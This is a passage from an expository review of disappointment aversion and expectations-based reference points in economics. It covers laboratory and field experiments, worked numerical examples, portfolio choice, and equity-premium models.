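The difference in weights also affects spending. Suppose γ is 0.6, so a dollar of news about next year counts as 60 cents. If the person unexpectedly receives $10, spending it now feels like a gain of 10, while planning to spend it next year feels like a gain of 6. If she unexpectedly loses $10, cutting back now feels like a loss of 20, while cutting next year's plans feels like a loss of 12. She therefore spends small windfalls at once and postpones small cuts. If γ were below one half, she would abandon a plan to spend equally in both years, because the pleasure of spending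 more than planned today would outweigh the pain of cutting next year's plans.

The 2009 model also addresses a problem with the earlier theory, which implied that someone who expects large risks to her income should hardly mind a small bet. In the newer model, losing $10 today slightly lowers every level of future consumption she might reach. She feels this as a pure loss, however uncertain next year's income is, because the news about the bet arrives separately. Treating a small bet in isolation therefore need not be a mistake if she feels each piece of news as it comes.

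In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, however, a person has fully absorbed the news by the next period, and her old expectation no longer affects her. They acknowledge that this rules out gradual adjustment, which the estimates from the game shows suggest. The model allows a contestant to be bold straight after a setback, but it doesn't allow an earlier hope to keep her bold in later periods.

Experiments on the frequency of feedback give at least indirect evidence that people dislike piecemeal news. In 1997, Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters let students bet part of $2 in each round on a gamble with a two-thirds chance of losing the stake and a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times it. One group chose a stake and saw the result every round. The other chose a stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The second group bet much more, even at the start.

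Gul's theory can produce this difference. With linear utility, a person takes a single bet only if her β is below 0.25, but she takes three bets with one combined result if her β is below about 0.56. Ordinary loss aversion around the status quo can also produce the difference, since a student who lost ended the round with less money than before.

Gneezy and Potters's frequent-feedback group also had more chances to change its bets. In 2005, Charles Bellemare and colleagues separated the effects of feedback and flexibility by adding a group that saw every result but could change its bet only every three rounds. They found that feedback accounted for most of the difference between the original groups. The same year, Michael Haigh and John List repeated the original comparison with professional traders and undergraduates, and the traders responded more strongly to frequent feedback.

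## Experiments on whether expectations serve as the reference point

The students' dislike of frequent feedback in Gneezy and Potters's experiment could come from disappointment or from ordinary loss aversion relative to the status quo. To separate the two, researchers have either asked people how outcomes feel or changed what people expect without changing what they own.

### How expectations change the feeling

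In *Decision affect theory*, Barbara Mellers and three other psychologists had 67 students at Berkeley watch a pointer spin on a pie chart and stop at one of two outcomes. One outcome was always $0, and the other was a win or loss of $5.40 to $56.70, with a probability between 9% and 94%. After each spin, the students rated their feelings from 50 (extremely elated) to −50 (extremely disappointed).

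Students rated winning $56.70 at 46 on average when the chance of winning was 9%, but only 36 when it was 94%. They rated losing the same amount at −45 when the loss was unlikely and −35 when it was likely. An unlikely win of $5.40 pleased them more than a likely win of $9.70, so surprise could outweigh the amount won. Getting nothing felt worse when they had missed a larger or more probable prize, and it felt good when they had escaped a loss.

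In a second experiment, 47 people rated gambles in which neither outcome was zero. At even odds, a win of $8 scored 26 when the alternative was losing $32, and 0 when the alternative was winning $32. A loss of $8 scored 3 when the alternative was losing $32, and −26 when it was winning $32. People who compared outcomes only with the status quo would have rated the $8 win the same both times.

Disappointment also had a larger estimated effect on the ratings than elation. For gambles with two outcomes, the effects were 41 and 29, on the scale that Mellers and her colleagues used for the value of money. For three outcomes, they were 15 and 8. This supports Bell's positive k and counts against the equal weights in Loomes and Sugden's theory. In the first experiment, feelings grew slightly more than proportionally with the gap in utility, as Loomes and Sugden assumed, but in the second the size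 of the gap hardly mattered.

It is less clear whether these feelings guide choices. The 47 people also chose between pairs of the gambles, and a rule that picked the gamble with the better average feeling matched their choices closely (a correlation of 0.89). But a version of expected utility with subjective probabilities made nearly the same predictions, and once Mellers and her colleagues controlled for it, the correlation fell to 0.26. The students may also have rated how good an outcome was for that particular gamble rather than how happy it made them.

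### Working for uncertain pay

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, randomly assigned expectations and observed behaviour. Students at the University of Bonn counted the zeros in tables of 150 digits for up to an hour and could stop whenever they liked. Each correct table added 20 cents to their earnings. Before starting, each student picked one of two sealed envelopes, which they could open only after they stopped working. One held a card awarding the student's earnings, and the other a card awarding a fixed sum instead. The fixed sum was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

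An expected-utility maximizer ignores the fixed sum, provided her dislike of counting doesn't depend on her income. If her envelope contains the fixed sum, her work earns her nothing, whether the sum is €3 or €7. Loss aversion around the status quo also predicts no difference between the groups, because both arrive with the same amount of money.

Disappointment aversion makes the fixed sum affect how long students work. In the choice-acclimating version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, with η = 1 and λ = 2, each additional table adds an average of 10 cents in consumption value. While a student's earnings are below the fixed sum, another table narrows the gap between her two possible payments, which adds 5 cents to its value. Above the fixed sum, another table widens the gap, which subtracts 5 cents. The value of a table therefore drops from 15 cents to 5 cents when her earnings reach the fixed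 sum. Many students should stop exactly at that point, and a higher fixed sum should keep them working longer.

Both predictions held. Students stopped at €7.37 on average when the fixed sum was €3 and at €9.22, 25% higher, when it was €7. The most common stopping point in each group was the fixed sum.

The students might have stopped at €3 only because the instructions kept mentioning it. Abeler and colleagues therefore ran two more versions, with 60 students each. One kept the reason for stopping at €3 but removed the number from the cards, and the other kept the number but removed the reason:

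| Cards in the two envelopes | Does stopping at €3 prevent disappointment? | Share who stopped at €3 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, or €3 | Yes | 15.0% |
| Earnings, or €7 | No | 1.7% |
| €5 plus earnings, or €8 | Yes | 13.3% |
| Earnings, or earnings plus €3 | No | 3.3% |

In the last version each table paid only 10 cents, but 65% of the students counted enough tables to reach €3, so lack of stamina explains few of the stops at that amount. Gratitude for higher pay is also an unlikely explanation, because another 60 students who received an extra €4 at the start worked no harder than the original €3 group. After the task, students were offered small bets, and those who turned down more of them had tended to stop closer to the fixed sum.

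This is good evidence against anchoring on a number and against the status quo as the only reference point, but it doesn't distinguish disappointment from distorted probabilities. Someone who felt no disappointment but gave the worse of two equally likely payments three-quarters of the weight would also value each table at 15 cents when their earnings were below the fixed sum and at 5 cents when they were above it. Abeler and colleagues list Loomes and Sugden's theory among those that make similar predictions, but because its D is symmetric, disappointment and elation cancel at even odds, and the fixed sum shouldn't matter.

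The result has also proved fragile. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, reports that Colin Camerer and colleagues replicated it only weakly in 2016, with a much larger sample. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, replaced the fixed sum with a lottery. If expectations were the reference point, effort should have risen steadily with them, but in some cases it fell.

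### Keeping an object one expected to keep

People often demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. This is the endowment effect, and the usual explanation is that parting with a possession feels like a loss from the status quo. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, it feels like a loss because the owner expected to keep the object. An experimenter can test this by giving everyone an object and varying the chance that they can exchange it.

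Suppose a woman receives a mug and may get the chance to swap it for a pen. With η = 1 and λ = 3, if she expects that she will almost certainly have to keep the mug but then gets the chance to swap, she keeps it even when she values it only slightly more than half as much as the pen. If she expects that she will almost certainly be free to swap, and picks the best plan she would carry out, she keeps the mug only if she values it at least as much as the pen.

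Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster ran such a test in 2011 and found, as the theory predicts, that people who were less likely to be able to exchange their object were more inclined to keep it. Everyone had been given the object, so ownership alone can't explain the difference. A second experiment, on how much people valued an item, also supported the theory.

Heffetz and List went further and removed ownership altogether in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, the working-paper version of a 2014 article. In two laboratory experiments, they treated a mug and a pen identically except for how likely people thought they were to end up owning each. They found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of the endowment effect.

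A null result in this kind of experiment is hard to interpret, because the theory doesn't always predict a change. By Heffetz's calculations, a woman with the same η and λ who picks her best plan becomes readier to swap only when her chance of being able to swap exceeds five in six. Raising the chance from 10% to 80% would therefore make no difference even if the theory were right. If she settles on another plan that she would carry out, her behaviour could change at a lower chance.

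Heffetz suggests the conflict may also arise because expectations have to sink in before they affect behaviour. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a recently held belief is enough to set the reference point. But people in an experiment may understand a probability within seconds without getting used to what it implies. Heffetz therefore repeated earlier designs and added demonstrations in which people watched the relevant chances play out many times. Behaviour moved in the direction the theory predicts in two exchange experiments with 480 people, but not in two table-counting experiments with 127 and 120 people.

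The exchange results fit the idea that expectations need time or experience before they act as a reference point. But repeated demonstrations also draw attention to the object that comes up most often, and that attention may be why people favour it. The counting task may have failed because vivid probabilities are not enough by themselves or, as Heffetz suspects, because the task is a poor test of the theory.

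### People who react in opposite ways

Most of these experiments assume that everyone gives losses more weight than gains. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, point out that a sizeable minority give gains more weight. The theory predicts the opposite reaction from these gain-seeking people, so the average reaction can be close to zero even if everyone responds to expectations.

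Campos-Mercade and colleagues ran their larger experiment with 1,024 participants in Bonn. Each participant received one of two objects at random and said how much they liked and wanted both. The researchers classed participants as more loss-averse if they favoured the object they had received. Everyone then received one of two new objects and chose whether to keep it or exchange it. Some participants always got what they chose, while the others faced a 50% chance that the experimenters would exchange the object regardless of their choice.

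With forced exchange, choosing to keep the object amounts to accepting a coin toss between the two objects, while choosing to exchange it guarantees the other one. Loss-averse people should therefore be keener to exchange, because the toss exposes them to disappointment. In the choice-acclimating version with η = 1, the keenness depends on λ:

| λ | How much the object must be worth, relative to the other, for the person to try to keep it |
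|---|---|
| 0.5 (gain-seeking) | 0.6 times as much |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.5 | 1.67 times as much |

If the choice is free, the person keeps whichever object she likes more, whatever her λ.

On average, forced exchange had no effect, with about 38% of people choosing to exchange in each condition. But the effect clearly depended on λ. According to the fitted line, forced exchange made someone with a λ of 1 about 12 percentage points less likely to choose to exchange, and someone with a λ of 2.5 about 21 points more likely. Only 417 participants took part after Campos-Mercade and colleagues registered their predictions, but the main results held in both that group and the earlier one.

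Some people's attachment to what they already have could explain part of the pattern. In the free condition, people who had favoured their first object were also more likely to keep their second. Under forced exchange, however, the same people were slightly more likely to give the second object up, which a dislike of uncertain outcomes can explain but attachment can't.

The other experiment used 500 people recruited at the University of California, San Diego, who chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row. Otherwise they received $20 or nothing, regardless of their work. In one version they had a 45% chance of receiving $20 and a 5% chance of receiving nothing, and in the other these chances were reversed. Both versions showed the same amounts on the screen, so anchoring on a number is a less plausible explanation than in the table-counting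 experiment.

With η = 1 and λ = 1.5, a row is worth 12 cents to a worker when the alternative is probably $20, because earning more reduces her possible disappointment at missing the $20. A row is worth only 8 cents when the alternative is probably nothing, because earning more then increases the amount she might miss. People chose to do roughly 26% more work when the alternative was probably $20, and the increase was generally larger for those who were more loss-averse.

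The theory still doesn't fit the detailed results well. Gain-seeking people should have worked less when the alternative was probably $20, but on average they worked slightly more. In the exchange experiment, the fitted effect changed sign at a λ of about 1.5 instead of the predicted 1, so some mildly loss-averse people reacted in the direction opposite to the prediction. Loss aversion measured from lottery choices did not predict the effort response, although a similar measure had predicted stopping points in Abeler and colleagues' experiment. Campos-Mercade and colleagues attribute some of this to noisy measurement, and accept that attention, anchoring and the status quo may also affect behaviour.

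### Losing a prize after high and low hopes

In these experiments, people choose while the outcome is still uncertain, but the employee with the $5,000 bonus already knows that she won't get $10,000. Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, came closer to her situation by resolving the uncertainty before people chose.

Each of 65 students at the University of Arizona received ten marbles, either one or seven of them blue. They put the marbles in a bag and drew one, and a blue marble won them a water bottle that sold for about $14 in the university bookstore. They knew that a decision task would follow, but they learned only after the draw that it involved buying or selling the bottle. Winners then named the lowest price at which they would sell the bottle, and losers the highest price at which they would buy one. A randomly drawn price determined whether they traded,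 so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

The revealing comparison is between people who lost after a 70% chance of winning a bottle and people who lost after a 10% chance. Neither group had a bottle, but the first had had good reason to expect one. If the old chances still served as the reference point, with η = 1 and λ = 3, the first group should have been willing to pay up to 85% of what the bottle was worth to them and the second up to 55%, so the higher chance should have raised the price they would pay by about half.

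The 14 losers with high hopes offered $4.22 on average, and the 15 with low hopes offered $4.12. Winners asked for about $3 more than losers offered, so owning the bottle had a much larger effect. Smith concludes that possession strongly affects how people value an object and that past expectations matter little.

The evidence on past expectations is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The predicted rise of about half would have added roughly $2.25 to the offers. The offers varied so widely that a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −$2.70 to $2.90, which includes an effect of that size. Smith argues that low power is an unlikely explanation because the effect of possession did show up, but that effect was larger and was estimated from more people.

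Timing is another difficulty. A student who draws a white marble may give up her hopes at once, in which case her old expectation no longer affects what she will pay. Or her expectations may never have adjusted to the chance of winning. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts an effect only if the expectation forms quickly enough for the experiment and then lasts after the bad news, and Smith's design can't show which of these conditions failed.

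*Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung, 2025) is about expected prices. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, expecting a low price can raise what a shopper will pay through the attachment effect and lower it through the comparison effect. The two effects can offset each other, so a small overall response wouldn't prove that the shopper has no reference point.

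### One expected level or a whole distribution

At the even odds used in the table-counting task, Bell's theory, which takes a single expected level as the reference point, and Kőszegi and Rabin's, which takes the whole distribution of expected outcomes, predict the same choices. In *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, Sprenger (2010) designed an experiment in which single-level theories and Kőszegi and Rabin's theory can predict different choices. Half of the 136 participants, all students in San Diego, saw lists in which a sure amount, such as $10, stayed the same while the alternative offered a rising chance of $30. The other half saw lists in which a gamble, such as an even chance of $30, stayed the same while the sure alternative rose.

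Bell, Loomes and Sugden, and Gul all predict the same attitude to risk in both groups. In Gul's theory with a straight-line u and β = 1, for example, an even chance of $30 is worth $10. A person who starts with a sure $10 should therefore need at least a 50% chance of $30 to give it up, and a person who starts with a 50% chance of $30 should need at least $10.

If people take the fixed option as their reference point, Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts that they will be more averse to risk when that option is a sure amount than when it is a gamble. With η = 1 and λ = 3.4, the value Sprenger estimated from the lists with a fixed sure amount, someone who starts with $10 requires a 52% chance of $30, and otherwise nothing, to give it up. Someone who starts with that gamble already expects risk and is neutral towards it, so she will give it up only for at least its average payoff, almost $16.

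The results matched this pattern. Students who started with a sure amount were clearly risk-averse, while those who started with a gamble were close to neutral on average. Risk-averse answers were nearly twice as common in the first group, and the odds of giving one were 3.2 to 3.8 times as high, depending on which other characteristics Sprenger controlled for. Another 76 people, who answered both kinds of question, showed a similar difference.

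Neither a single expected level nor a fixed distortion of probabilities explains these results, and it isn't clear that expectations do either. Nobody had told the students that they would receive the fixed option, and they knew they were about to choose. If they had correctly foreseen their choices and picked the best plan, as Kőszegi and Rabin assume, both groups should have shown the same attitude to risk. Sprenger suggests that people adopt whatever they focus on first as their reference point, which would make the results an effect of attention as much as of expectation.

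Sprenger also tried to strengthen attachment to the fixed option by stapling miniature banknotes to some of the answer sheets, but this made almost no difference. A harder test used choices between two gambles. When the fixed gamble paid $30 or $10 and the alternative paid $30 or nothing, the theory predicted the typical answers well without any new estimates. When the $30-or-nothing gamble was the fixed one instead, the theory predicted neutrality, but this prediction failed at intermediate probabilities. Several students answered those questions inconsistently, so confusion may have contributed.

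*Framing, Expectations and Reference Points* (März, 2016) provides more evidence that the first thing people notice matters. A day before the experiment, everyone received an e-mail promising an even chance of €7.50 or €12.50. One group's e-mail stated those amounts directly. Another group read that they would receive €5 plus either €2.50 or €7.50, and a third that they would receive €15 and lose either €2.50 or €7.50. The possible payments were identical, so anyone who worked them out should have had the same expectation.

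After learning what they had earned, people could keep it or bet it. Among those who got only €7.50, both reworded e-mails led to more caution than the plain one. Among those who got €12.50, the wording made no difference. März suggests that disappointment brings the first number back to mind. However, simple anchoring doesn't explain this well, because the bets paid €2.50 or €10, both far below €15, so a person who compared everything with €15 should have become less cautious. The effect also needs replication, because it appeared in only one payment group.

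März describes a related experiment by Song that varied the expectations themselves. A day ahead, people received e-mails giving them different chances of the same starting amounts. Those with higher average expectations later took more risk, as Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicted for this experiment. The day's wait also gave expectations more time to form than the few minutes in Smith's experiment.

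### Disappointed bidders

Outside the laboratory, expectations last longer and the stakes are real, but researchers seldom control what people expect. Smith's review includes studies finding that police performed worse after receiving smaller pay awards than they had expected, and that domestic violence rose after American football teams lost unexpectedly. Both results depend on the researchers' estimates of what people expected.

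Backus, Blake and Masterov (2017), in *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit*, inferred bidders' expectations from online auctions in which the price rises as people bid. Someone who has been the highest bidder for several days has reason to think she will win. For bidders who lost abruptly, each additional day in the lead raised the chance of leaving the marketplace by 6 percentage points. Time in the lead had no such effect on losing bidders who could already tell from higher competing bids that they might lose. More experienced bidders were less sensitive to disappointment.

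The strongest part of this evidence is the comparison between bidders who lost suddenly and those who had some warning. People who bid early may differ from other bidders, for instance by shopping on the site only occasionally, but such differences should have affected both groups of losers. However, a bidder who leads for days may begin to think of the item as hers, and losing it suddenly would then feel like losing a possession. A rival's earlier bid would have ended that feeling as well as lowered her expectations, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

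A newcomer who loses at the last moment may also leave without being especially upset, because she has learned that a long lead is worth little and decided that further bidding is a waste of time. Experienced bidders already know this, so their weaker reaction is consistent with either disappointment or learning.

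## Disappointment-averse investors: portfolios and prices

An investor can avoid disappointment by never buying shares. In *Why stocks may disappoint*, Ang, Bekaert and Liu (2005) cite studies in which a majority of US households held no shares, although shares had long paid much more on average than safe assets. To explain this, they use Gul's theory, in which disappointing outcomes get 1+β times their normal weight.

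### When to buy any shares at all

Suppose a person divides her savings between a safe asset and a risky one. Each dollar in the risky asset earns g more than a dollar in the safe one with probability p, and l less otherwise. If u is a straight line, Gul's formula makes each dollar she moves into the risky asset worth this much to her:

[p·g − (1+β)(1−p)·l] ÷ [1 + β(1−p)]

She therefore holds some of the risky asset only if:

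p·g > (1+β)(1−p)·l

With even odds, a 20% gain and a 10% loss, the left side is 10% and the right side is 5% times 1+β. Anyone with a β of 1 or more stays out, even though the risky asset earns 5% more on average. For an investor with a β of 1.5, putting $1,000 into it is as bad as a sure loss of about $14. Betting against the asset would be worse, because she would lose 20% half the time.

The curvature of u doesn't change this cutoff. If she holds very little of the asset, u is almost straight over the range of possible outcomes, and if she holds more, a concave u makes the asset less attractive. If her β is below the cutoff, the curvature affects only how much she buys.

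For an expected-utility investor β is zero, so the condition requires only that the risky asset earn more on average. If an investor with $10,000 and square-root utility invests $100 in the example, she gains $5 on average, and the risk costs her about half a cent. If she invests $1,000, she gains $50 on average, and the risk costs her about 56 cents. The gain grows in proportion to the investment but the cost grows with its square, so a small enough investment is always worthwhile. For a disappointment-averse investor, the main cost of risk also grows in proportion to the investment (first-order risk aversion), so investing less doesn't help.

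Bell's model has a cutoff too. The average gain in the example is 5% and the deduction is k × 0.25 × 30%, so a person doesn't invest if k is above two-thirds.

### The US stock market

Ang and colleagues applied the condition to quarterly US returns from 1926 to 1998. Shares returned 10.6% a year on average and Treasury bills 4.1%, and the standard deviation of share returns was about 22%. When many returns are possible, the investor compares the average excess gain with 1+β times the average excess loss. An investor who judges her results every quarter holds no shares if her β is about 0.66 or higher.

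Their calculations also show how much she holds below that cutoff. Relative risk aversion measures the curvature of u. It is 0.5 for square-root utility, and a common choice in finance is 2.

| β | Share of savings in stocks, relative risk aversion of 2 | Relative risk aversion of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 93% | 37% |
| 0.18 | 63% | 25% |
| 0.33 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.54 | 14% | 5% |
| 0.66 or more | 0% | 0% |

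Under expected utility, investors hold few stocks only if they are extremely risk averse. In a simplified version of the market, an investor who keeps just 5% of her savings in stocks must have a relative risk aversion of 33.7. Someone that cautious would value an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 at about $51,000.

The holdings in the table are imprecise, because even 73 years of data give only a rough estimate of the average return on shares. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the standard errors are about 27 percentage points. The cutoff is low compared with the experimental estimates. The median French student in Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt's data had a β of about 1.2 at even odds, high enough to keep an investor out of the market altogether.

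How often an investor judges her results matters as well. Ang and colleagues give three examples of a market with two equally likely outcomes, each fitted to the same data:

| Period | Excess gain | Excess loss | β at which she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 13.7% | 9.1% | 0.50 |
| Half-year | 21.3% | 12.0% | 0.78 |
| Year | 35.0% | 15.5% | 1.26 |

Over a longer period, the average gain grows faster than the typical swing, so losses become less likely to outweigh gains. Ang and colleagues still conclude that the length of the period hardly matters, because the cutoff in their fuller calculations rises only from 0.66 for a quarter to 0.77 for a year. This result is hard to reconcile with their annual example, in which a realistic spread of returns gives a cutoff of about 1.8.

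The model also predicts that people will leave the market when interest rates are high. In a version where high rates predict a lower return on shares relative to bills, the cutoff drops from 0.67 at an interest rate of 3.9% to 0.26 at 12.1%. However, the interest rate did not significantly predict returns over the full period.

These results all assume that the portfolio is the investor's only risk. In Gul's theory, someone whose β is well above the cutoff might still buy a few shares if they already bear a large risk, such as an uncertain salary.

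Investors with Kőszegi and Rabin's preferences also hold fewer shares. In an example from *Reference dependence and endogenous anchors* (Guasoni and Meireles-Rodrigues, 2023), an investor who would otherwise put 50% of her savings in stocks starts with about 16% if her horizon is 5.2 years. She holds more if her horizon is longer. At shorter horizons, she would carry out any of many plans if she expected to, and these plans aim for one or more exact amounts. She then gets the same amount across a range of ordinary market conditions, so she has less to be disappointed about.

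### Plans the investor won't keep

Suppose an investor with a straight-line u and a β of 1.5 can buy the asset that gains 20% or loses 10% in each of two years. The safe asset pays no interest, and she cares only about her wealth at the end. She considers putting $100 into the risky asset in the first year, then $150 if that year goes well and nothing if it goes badly. This plan gives her a 25% chance of gaining $50, a 25% chance of gaining $5 and a 50% chance of losing $10. Gul's formula values it at 71 cents, so it is better than staying out.

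If the first year goes well, she is $20 ahead and looks at the second year afresh. Finishing $5 ahead would now disappoint her, although it counted as a pleasant surprise when she made the plan and expected only 71 cents. The second investment is now worth −$2.14 to her, so she drops it. But without it, the first investment is worth −$1.43, so an investor who foresees her change of mind buys neither investment.

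In *Dynamic portfolio selection under generalized disappointment aversion* (2026, first posted in 2024), Liang, Wang and colleagues study this problem for an investor who can trade at every moment. They look for an equilibrium strategy, a plan that she never has reason to abandon, even briefly, if she expects to follow it afterwards. They mostly consider strategies that depend on the date but not on how the market has performed.

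With Gul's preferences, the only equilibrium strategy of this kind is to hold no shares, for any positive β, however small. Their example of a share with an average return of 6% a year and a volatility of 30% shows why. If returns follow a bell curve, an investor who judges the share over a year stays out only if her β is above about 0.65. Over a single day the cutoff is about 0.03, because the average gain is tiny compared with a day's ups and downs. The cutoff approaches zero as the period gets shorter. This result is too strong to explain who owns shares, since it would keep out everyone with any disappointment aversion.

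Under generalised disappointment aversion, where an outcome disappoints only below a fraction δ of the certainty equivalent, the investor does hold shares. Liang and colleagues compare her with Robert Merton's standard expected-utility investor, who always keeps the same share of her wealth in stocks:

average excess return ÷ (relative risk aversion × variance)

For the share in the example and a relative risk aversion of 1, this is 0.06 ÷ 0.09, or 67%. The disappointment-averse investor holds less than that throughout. With β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and a three-year horizon, her holding first drifts down, then climbs towards 67% as the end approaches. With only a few days left, she is very unlikely to finish 10% below what she expects, so she behaves almost like Merton's investor.

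Ang and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by having the investor compare each period's result with that period's certainty equivalent, which already allows for her later choices. If returns are independent from one period to the next, she holds the same share of stocks whatever her horizon. They also consider an investor who instead cares only about final wealth but foresees her later choices. With a β of 0.43, a relative risk aversion of 2 and half-year periods, she puts 44% in stocks when two periods remain and 34% when one remains.

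### The equity premium

US shares have historically returned about 7% a year and safe assets about 0.8%, a gap known as the equity premium. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described this gap as a puzzle in 1985, because national consumption varies so little that expected utility theory can explain the gap only if people are implausibly risk-averse.

Economists usually study the puzzle by imagining identical people who live off the payments from shares, and working out the prices at which those people are content to hold all the shares. Routledge and Zin did this for six kinds of preferences, choosing the parameters that best matched historical prices. Expected utility produced a premium of 1.8 percentage points, and Gul's theory and generalised disappointment aversion each produced 2.0. Share returns in these models also varied far too little, with a standard deviation of about 4% compared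 with 16.5% in the data.

Gul's theory helps so little because people in this economy never have a nearly certain income. To match historical prices, attitudes to risk must also change with the economy. After a bad year, a dollar in another bad year must be worth 7.6 times as much as a dollar in a good year, compared with only about 1.2 times as much after a good year.

Routledge and Zin then let the volatility of consumption growth differ slightly, at 3.4% after a bad year and 3.7% after a good one. They report that generalised disappointment aversion with a straight-line u, β = 1.61 and δ = 0.93 matches their target exactly, including a premium of 8 points. Gul's theory still gives a premium of only 2.5 points. The worst return on shares is −7.7% after a bad year and −6.0% after a good one. They argue that the threshold for disappointment lies between these two figures, so people are very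 averse to risk after a bad year and neutral to it after a good one.

A threshold that matters only in bad times can make attitudes to risk change with the economy, but the reported parameters don't seem strong enough to explain the size of the premium on shares. In the paper's example, shares after a bad year lose 7.7% with a probability of 31.6% and otherwise gain 34.2%. By the paper's formula, an investor with these parameters would find that as good as a sure gain of about 14%. The safe asset pays only 1%, so she would try to buy more shares, which would push up their price.

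Marco Bonomo and colleagues extended the approach in 2011. According to Pagel's *Expectations-Based Reference-Dependent Preferences and Asset Pricing*, they added slow-moving risks to the economy and matched how predictable share returns are. People in their model become more risk-averse when consumption is low, because they are more likely to be disappointed. Pagel objects that the model doesn't reliably fit how people respond to bets, since it implies little aversion to small bets even in bad times.

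Pagel's own model uses Kőszegi and Rabin's 2009 theory of gains and losses from news. She took the weight on losses from experiments with mugs and pens instead of choosing it to fit prices. The table gives her results for η = 1 and λ = 3, with periods of half a year:

| Annual figures | Data | Expected utility | Pagel's basic model | With slowly changing beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity premium | 6.3% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
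| Volatility of the premium | 19.4% | 2.7% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| Average interest rate | 0.9% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Volatility of the interest rate | 1.0% | 0% | 14.2% | 3.8% |

The basic model comes close to matching the data on shares but fails badly on interest rates. After bad news, people want to put off cutting their consumption until their expectations have fallen. But total consumption is limited, so they can't all do this at once, and interest rates must jump to stop them from trying to borrow. If beliefs adjust slowly, interest rates become much steadier, but share prices then vary too little.

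Modelers are again free to choose the length of the period. With annual periods and the other parameters unchanged, the premium in the basic model falls to 2.3%. The model also implies that people would give up about 43% of their consumption to make the rest perfectly steady, compared with 3% under expected utility.

### What a good fit can show

If a model fits prices, a certain pattern of preferences could have produced them. The evidence is stronger when the model's parameters come from elsewhere, as most of Pagel's do, than when a researcher picks them to match the prices, as Routledge and Zin did. But even then, we can't tell from portfolios and prices, just as we can't from choices between gambles, whether investors dread disappointment or distort probabilities. Ang and colleagues find the best portfolio by giving good returns less probability and then solving an ordinary expected-utility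 problem.

Models without disappointment can fit many of the same prices. In one by John Campbell and John Cochrane, people compare their consumption with what they are used to. Prices alone may not show which model is right, but the bets people would accept can help. Pagel calculates that a person with $300,000 in Campbell and Cochrane's model would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $50,000, however much she could win. In Pagel's model, she would accept if she could win more than about $190,000.

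Explaining who owns shares also partly conflicts with explaining their price. Ang and colleagues take returns as given and ask who stays out of the market. If everyone's β were above the cutoff, nobody would hold shares at current prices, and prices would have to fall until somebody did. A fuller model would need people with different degrees of disappointment aversion. Those who stayed out would affect prices only by leaving the others to hold all the shares.

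A direct test of the psychology would also need to measure what investors expected. Gul's theory and its generalised version rule out any effect of past hopes on which shares people buy. Price data can't test this, because they don't record what anyone had hoped for.

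## Lowering one's hopes, and whether disappointment should count

If falling short of an expectation hurts, an investor could protect herself by expecting very little. In Bell's model, with elation weighted at 0.2 and disappointment at 0.6, a 50% chance of $10,000 is worth $4,000 to someone who expects the average payoff of $5,000, but $6,000 to someone who expects nothing. The model therefore implies that everyone should want the lowest possible expectations. *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment* (Gollier and Muermann, 2009) calls Bell's theory incomplete for this reason.

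Their own theory, published in final form in 2010, adds the pleasure of looking forward to something. One of their examples is a runner with three months to train for a marathon. If he is optimistic, he enjoys those months but risks a disappointing race. If he is pessimistic, the months are gloomy, but he will probably do better than he expected.

### Choosing what to expect

Let U(c, y) be the utility of getting c after expecting y. It rises with c and falls with y. Once she has picked a gamble, a person chooses the y that maximises:

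s·U(y, y) + average of U(c, y)

The first term is the pleasure of anticipation, measured by the utility of getting exactly what she expects. Its weight, s, is larger the more she enjoys anticipation and the longer she waits. The second term is her average utility when the outcome arrives, calculated with the true odds. As in Gul's theory, y is a certainty equivalent, but here it comes from the odds she chooses to believe. It must lie between the gamble's worst and best outcomes.

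Suppose U(c, y) = ln(c − y/2), so that each dollar she expects takes 50 cents off whatever she gets. This is a case of what Gollier and Muermann call additive habits. For an even chance of $100 or $200, the best expectations are:

| Weight on anticipation (s) | Best expectation | Chance of $200 she must believe in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | 0% |
| 1 | $122 | 35% |
| 2 | $154 | 72% |
| 3 | $168 | 84% |

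She expects the worst only if s is below two-thirds. Her expectation still depends on the true odds; for example, with s = 1, it rises from $122 to $146 if the chance of $200 rises to 80%. When a gamble has more than two outcomes, many beliefs lead to the same expectation, so the theory predicts her expectation but not which outcomes she thinks likely.

Early news helps her even if she can't act on it. With s = 1, the gamble is as good as a sure $134. If she could learn the result before settling on an expectation, the gamble would be as good as a sure $141, because she could then look forward to exactly what she would get.

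When gains and losses relative to expectations count in proportion to their size, the best expectation is either the highest or the lowest possible outcome. Sarver (2012), in *Optimal Reference Points and Anticipation*, describes a person who gets a dollar's worth of pleasure from each dollar she anticipates. Suppose each dollar she receives above that amount adds 50 cents' worth of pleasure, and each dollar she falls short subtracts $2 worth. With a single prize, she expects to win if her chance is above two-thirds and expects nothing if it is lower. Chen (2013), in *Optimistic versus Pessimistic*, also finds a cut-off chance of success, which depends on how strongly a person dislikes losses and how much she discounts the future.

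Sarver's version produces the common-ratio pattern:

| Option | Value if she prepares for nothing | Value if she anticipates the prize |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $375 | −$1,500 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $400 | −$2,400 |

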